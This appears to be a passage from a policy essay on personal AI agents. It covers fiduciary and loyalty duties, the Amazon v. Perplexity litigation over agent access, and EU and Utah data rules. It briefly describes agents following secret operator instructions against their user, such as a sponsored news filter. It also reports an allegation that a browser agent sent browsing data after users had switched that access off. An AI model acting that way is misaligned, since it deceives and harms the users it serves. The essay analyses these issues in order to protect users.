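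Personal agents fit Balkin's idea better than Facebook did. An agent makes individual judgements for its user, as a lawyer does, and it can't filter Ruth's mail without reading it. She may also be a paying customer. The objection about consent still applies in full, because she doesn't know what rule her agent uses to filter.

### Duties of loyalty for AI agents

Legal scholars have since shifted their focus from data to conduct. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) tries to establish what loyalty would require of companies that collect data, and whether it should bind all of them or only the most powerful. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, and finds that an operator may breach loyalty by giving an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's, a finding that applies directly to the sponsored filter. Stanford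 University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) would place the duty on both the company that trains the model and the one that runs the agent, especially where the stakes are high.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) addresses an operator's interest in keeping users engaged, and argues that a conflict of interest breaches fiduciary duty even if it does no harm. This would help Ruth a good deal, since she can hardly prove harm from an email she never saw. The paper also recommends that companies separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that decide how to train and evaluate the model. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that an agent with a conflict of interest should at least disclose it, and otherwise remove it or decline the task. It doesn't call for perfection, because the law doesn't require that of parents or guardians.

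A court would still need a way to recognise disloyalty. The Loyal Agents Initiative's *Loyal Agent Evals* tries to test for it with 47 scenarios, but warns that its pass rates describe only those scenarios. The agent it tested was also a stand-in rather than one of the initiative's own prototypes. A duty to serve a user's "best interests" could also be used to justify hiding celebrity gossip from Ruth, so the duty would need to defer to what she has asked for.

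None of this is yet law for AI agents in general. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* states that fiduciary duty doesn't extend to conversational AI. Senators introduced a bill based on Balkin's idea in December 2018, but Congress didn't pass it. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a draft AI AGENT Act in June that would give agents secure access to platforms, require the agents to be loyal to their users, and restrict what companies can do with users' data. Forkast described it as a discussion draft with no co-sponsors or hearings.

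The draft has weaknesses even if Congress takes it up. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports an analysis that found the draft treats agents as a shopping problem and not a speech problem, so platforms could keep favouring themselves outside commerce. The draft would therefore not cover much of what a news filter does. It also relies on the FTC, which has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that it may be hard to distinguish advertising to an agent from improperly interfering with it, and that duties of loyalty could disrupt businesses that depend on targeted advertising.

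Some consumer groups prefer specific prohibitions. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law for states that would forbid companies to use chat logs to choose or customise advertisements, limit profiling to what a user's express request requires, and let users sue. Such rules are easier to enforce than a duty of loyalty because a court can check whether a company used the logs. The bill would also let users download their chat logs in a form that other software can read. But a chat log contains only what the user provided and what the chatbot answered, so Ruth could download her conversations without getting the notes her agent had inferred from them.

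Existing state laws deal mostly with other dangers. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a New York law, in force since November 2025, that requires operators of AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they aren't talking to a person. Washington's law, which includes disclosure rules and protections for minors, takes effect in January 2027. An operator could comply with both laws and still send Ruth a biased briefing.

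### Why an independent agent needs permission

Even a perfectly loyal agent advocate is useless if it can't reach what it is supposed to read. A platform stores posts from Ruth's friends behind a login. Her agent can read them through an official connection, which the platform may refuse or charge for, or by signing in as Ruth, which the platform may detect and block.

It can be legally risky for an agent to sign in to a user's accounts, even with the user's permission. Power Ventures ran a service that brought people's social media accounts together in one place, much as a filtering agent would, and users willingly gave it their passwords. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access. Jones Day (2026) explains that continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter counted as unauthorised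 access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon relied on that precedent against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of users' Amazon accounts. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect.

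On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The ruling depended on how Comet works. As Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the page. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool and its user is the one accessing Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking law.

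The Ninth Circuit kept its ruling narrow, stating that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In a footnote, the court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the same page as McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves.

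On September 10, the Ninth Circuit again rejected Amazon's request to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law instead of hacking law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On December 1, the judge narrowed the suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, and the case was still undecided as of the latest report (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal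 Bid*, 2026).

The August ruling is most useful for an agent that Ruth runs on her own laptop, since such an agent would work much like Comet. An agent that signs in from its operator's servers looks more like Power Ventures, and the ruling doesn't settle which precedent would apply. The ruling also doesn't require platforms to let agents in. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on September 20, and customers who sent Muse to shop there got a notice about an unauthorised AI agent.

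### The platforms' reasons, and other people's messages

Perplexity has said that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon's stated objections are that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and collects data from their accounts. Meta had already said at launch that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages, though Ruth might prefer to avoid those pages.

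It is reasonable to ask agents to identify themselves, because a site that can't tell an agent from a person will find it harder to tell Ruth's agent from a thief's. But a platform that can recognise agents can also shut out its competitors' agents, so a law requiring identification would need to forbid platforms from blocking agents without a security reason.

Independent agents can abuse access too. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* reports that users sued Perplexity in November, alleging that its Comet browser sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history. These addresses can reveal searches and account numbers. The court hasn't ruled on the allegation.

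The people who write to Ruth have interests of their own. Esti Peshin's *When your AI reads someone else's messages too*, in The Jerusalem Post, discusses a ChatGPT plugin from August 2026 that can search a user's Apple Messages. The user has to grant access, but nobody asks or tells the other people in the conversation. OpenAI says the plugin reads messages only when a request requires it, keeps no standing index, and by default stores conversations on the user's computer. Peshin accepts these limits but argues that one person has still decided for everyone in the conversation. Although people have always been able to show a letter to a friend, an agent can search years of letters in seconds.

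Platforms can point to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a quiz app used its users' permission to collect data about their Facebook friends. The scandal is a strong argument against letting an operator keep or sell what other people write, but a weaker one against filtering, since a secretary also reads letters without asking the senders. An agent could process Ruth's messages on her own device, store no profile of her friends, and skip any conversation she marks as private, though her sister would still have to trust her to mark theirs.

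### European rules and Utah's law

European law already gives people some control over platforms' own filters. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main criteria their recommendation systems use. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of these systems that doesn't rely on profiling. Platforms can make that version inconvenient to use. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, an Amsterdam court ordered the company to keep Dutch users' choice of that version when they reopen its apps.

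These rules cover services that spread material to the public, so they probably don't apply to an agent that summarises one person's mail. An option without profiling would also defeat the purpose of a personal filter. The EU's AI Act applies to agents and bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, though a more expensive lease might not meet that threshold.

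The Digital Markets Act does more for independent agents. The companies it designates as gatekeepers, including Google, Meta and Amazon, must give users free, continuous, real-time access to the data they provide or generate on the covered services. Users can authorise another company, such as the maker of an agent, to receive this data. But a friend's posts aren't obviously data that Ruth provided or generated, so the right may not cover most of what a filter needs to read. The act also makes Meta open WhatsApp and Messenger to competing messaging services that ask to connect, but it has no equivalent rule for social networks.

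The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law aimed at manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The law could apply to an operator that exploits what it knows about a user's weaknesses, but the European Parliament and the member states would first have to agree on a text.

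Utah went further on social networks with its Digital Choice Act, which the governor signed in March 2025 with an effective date of July 1, 2026. It requires social media companies to let Utah residents take their data to another service. That data includes their social graph, the record of whom they are connected to and how they interact. Companies must also provide an open interface through which users can have that data shared. These rules address the problem that a new network is empty when someone joins it, but they also raise the privacy question again, because a social graph describes other people too.

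Neither approach guarantees that Ruth could move her user model from one agent to another. Utah's law applies to social media companies. Europe's general right to data portability covers data that people provide, and regulators interpret this as excluding what a company infers from that data. The operator of her old agent might have to hand over her messages but could keep its conclusion that she wants to hear about road closures.
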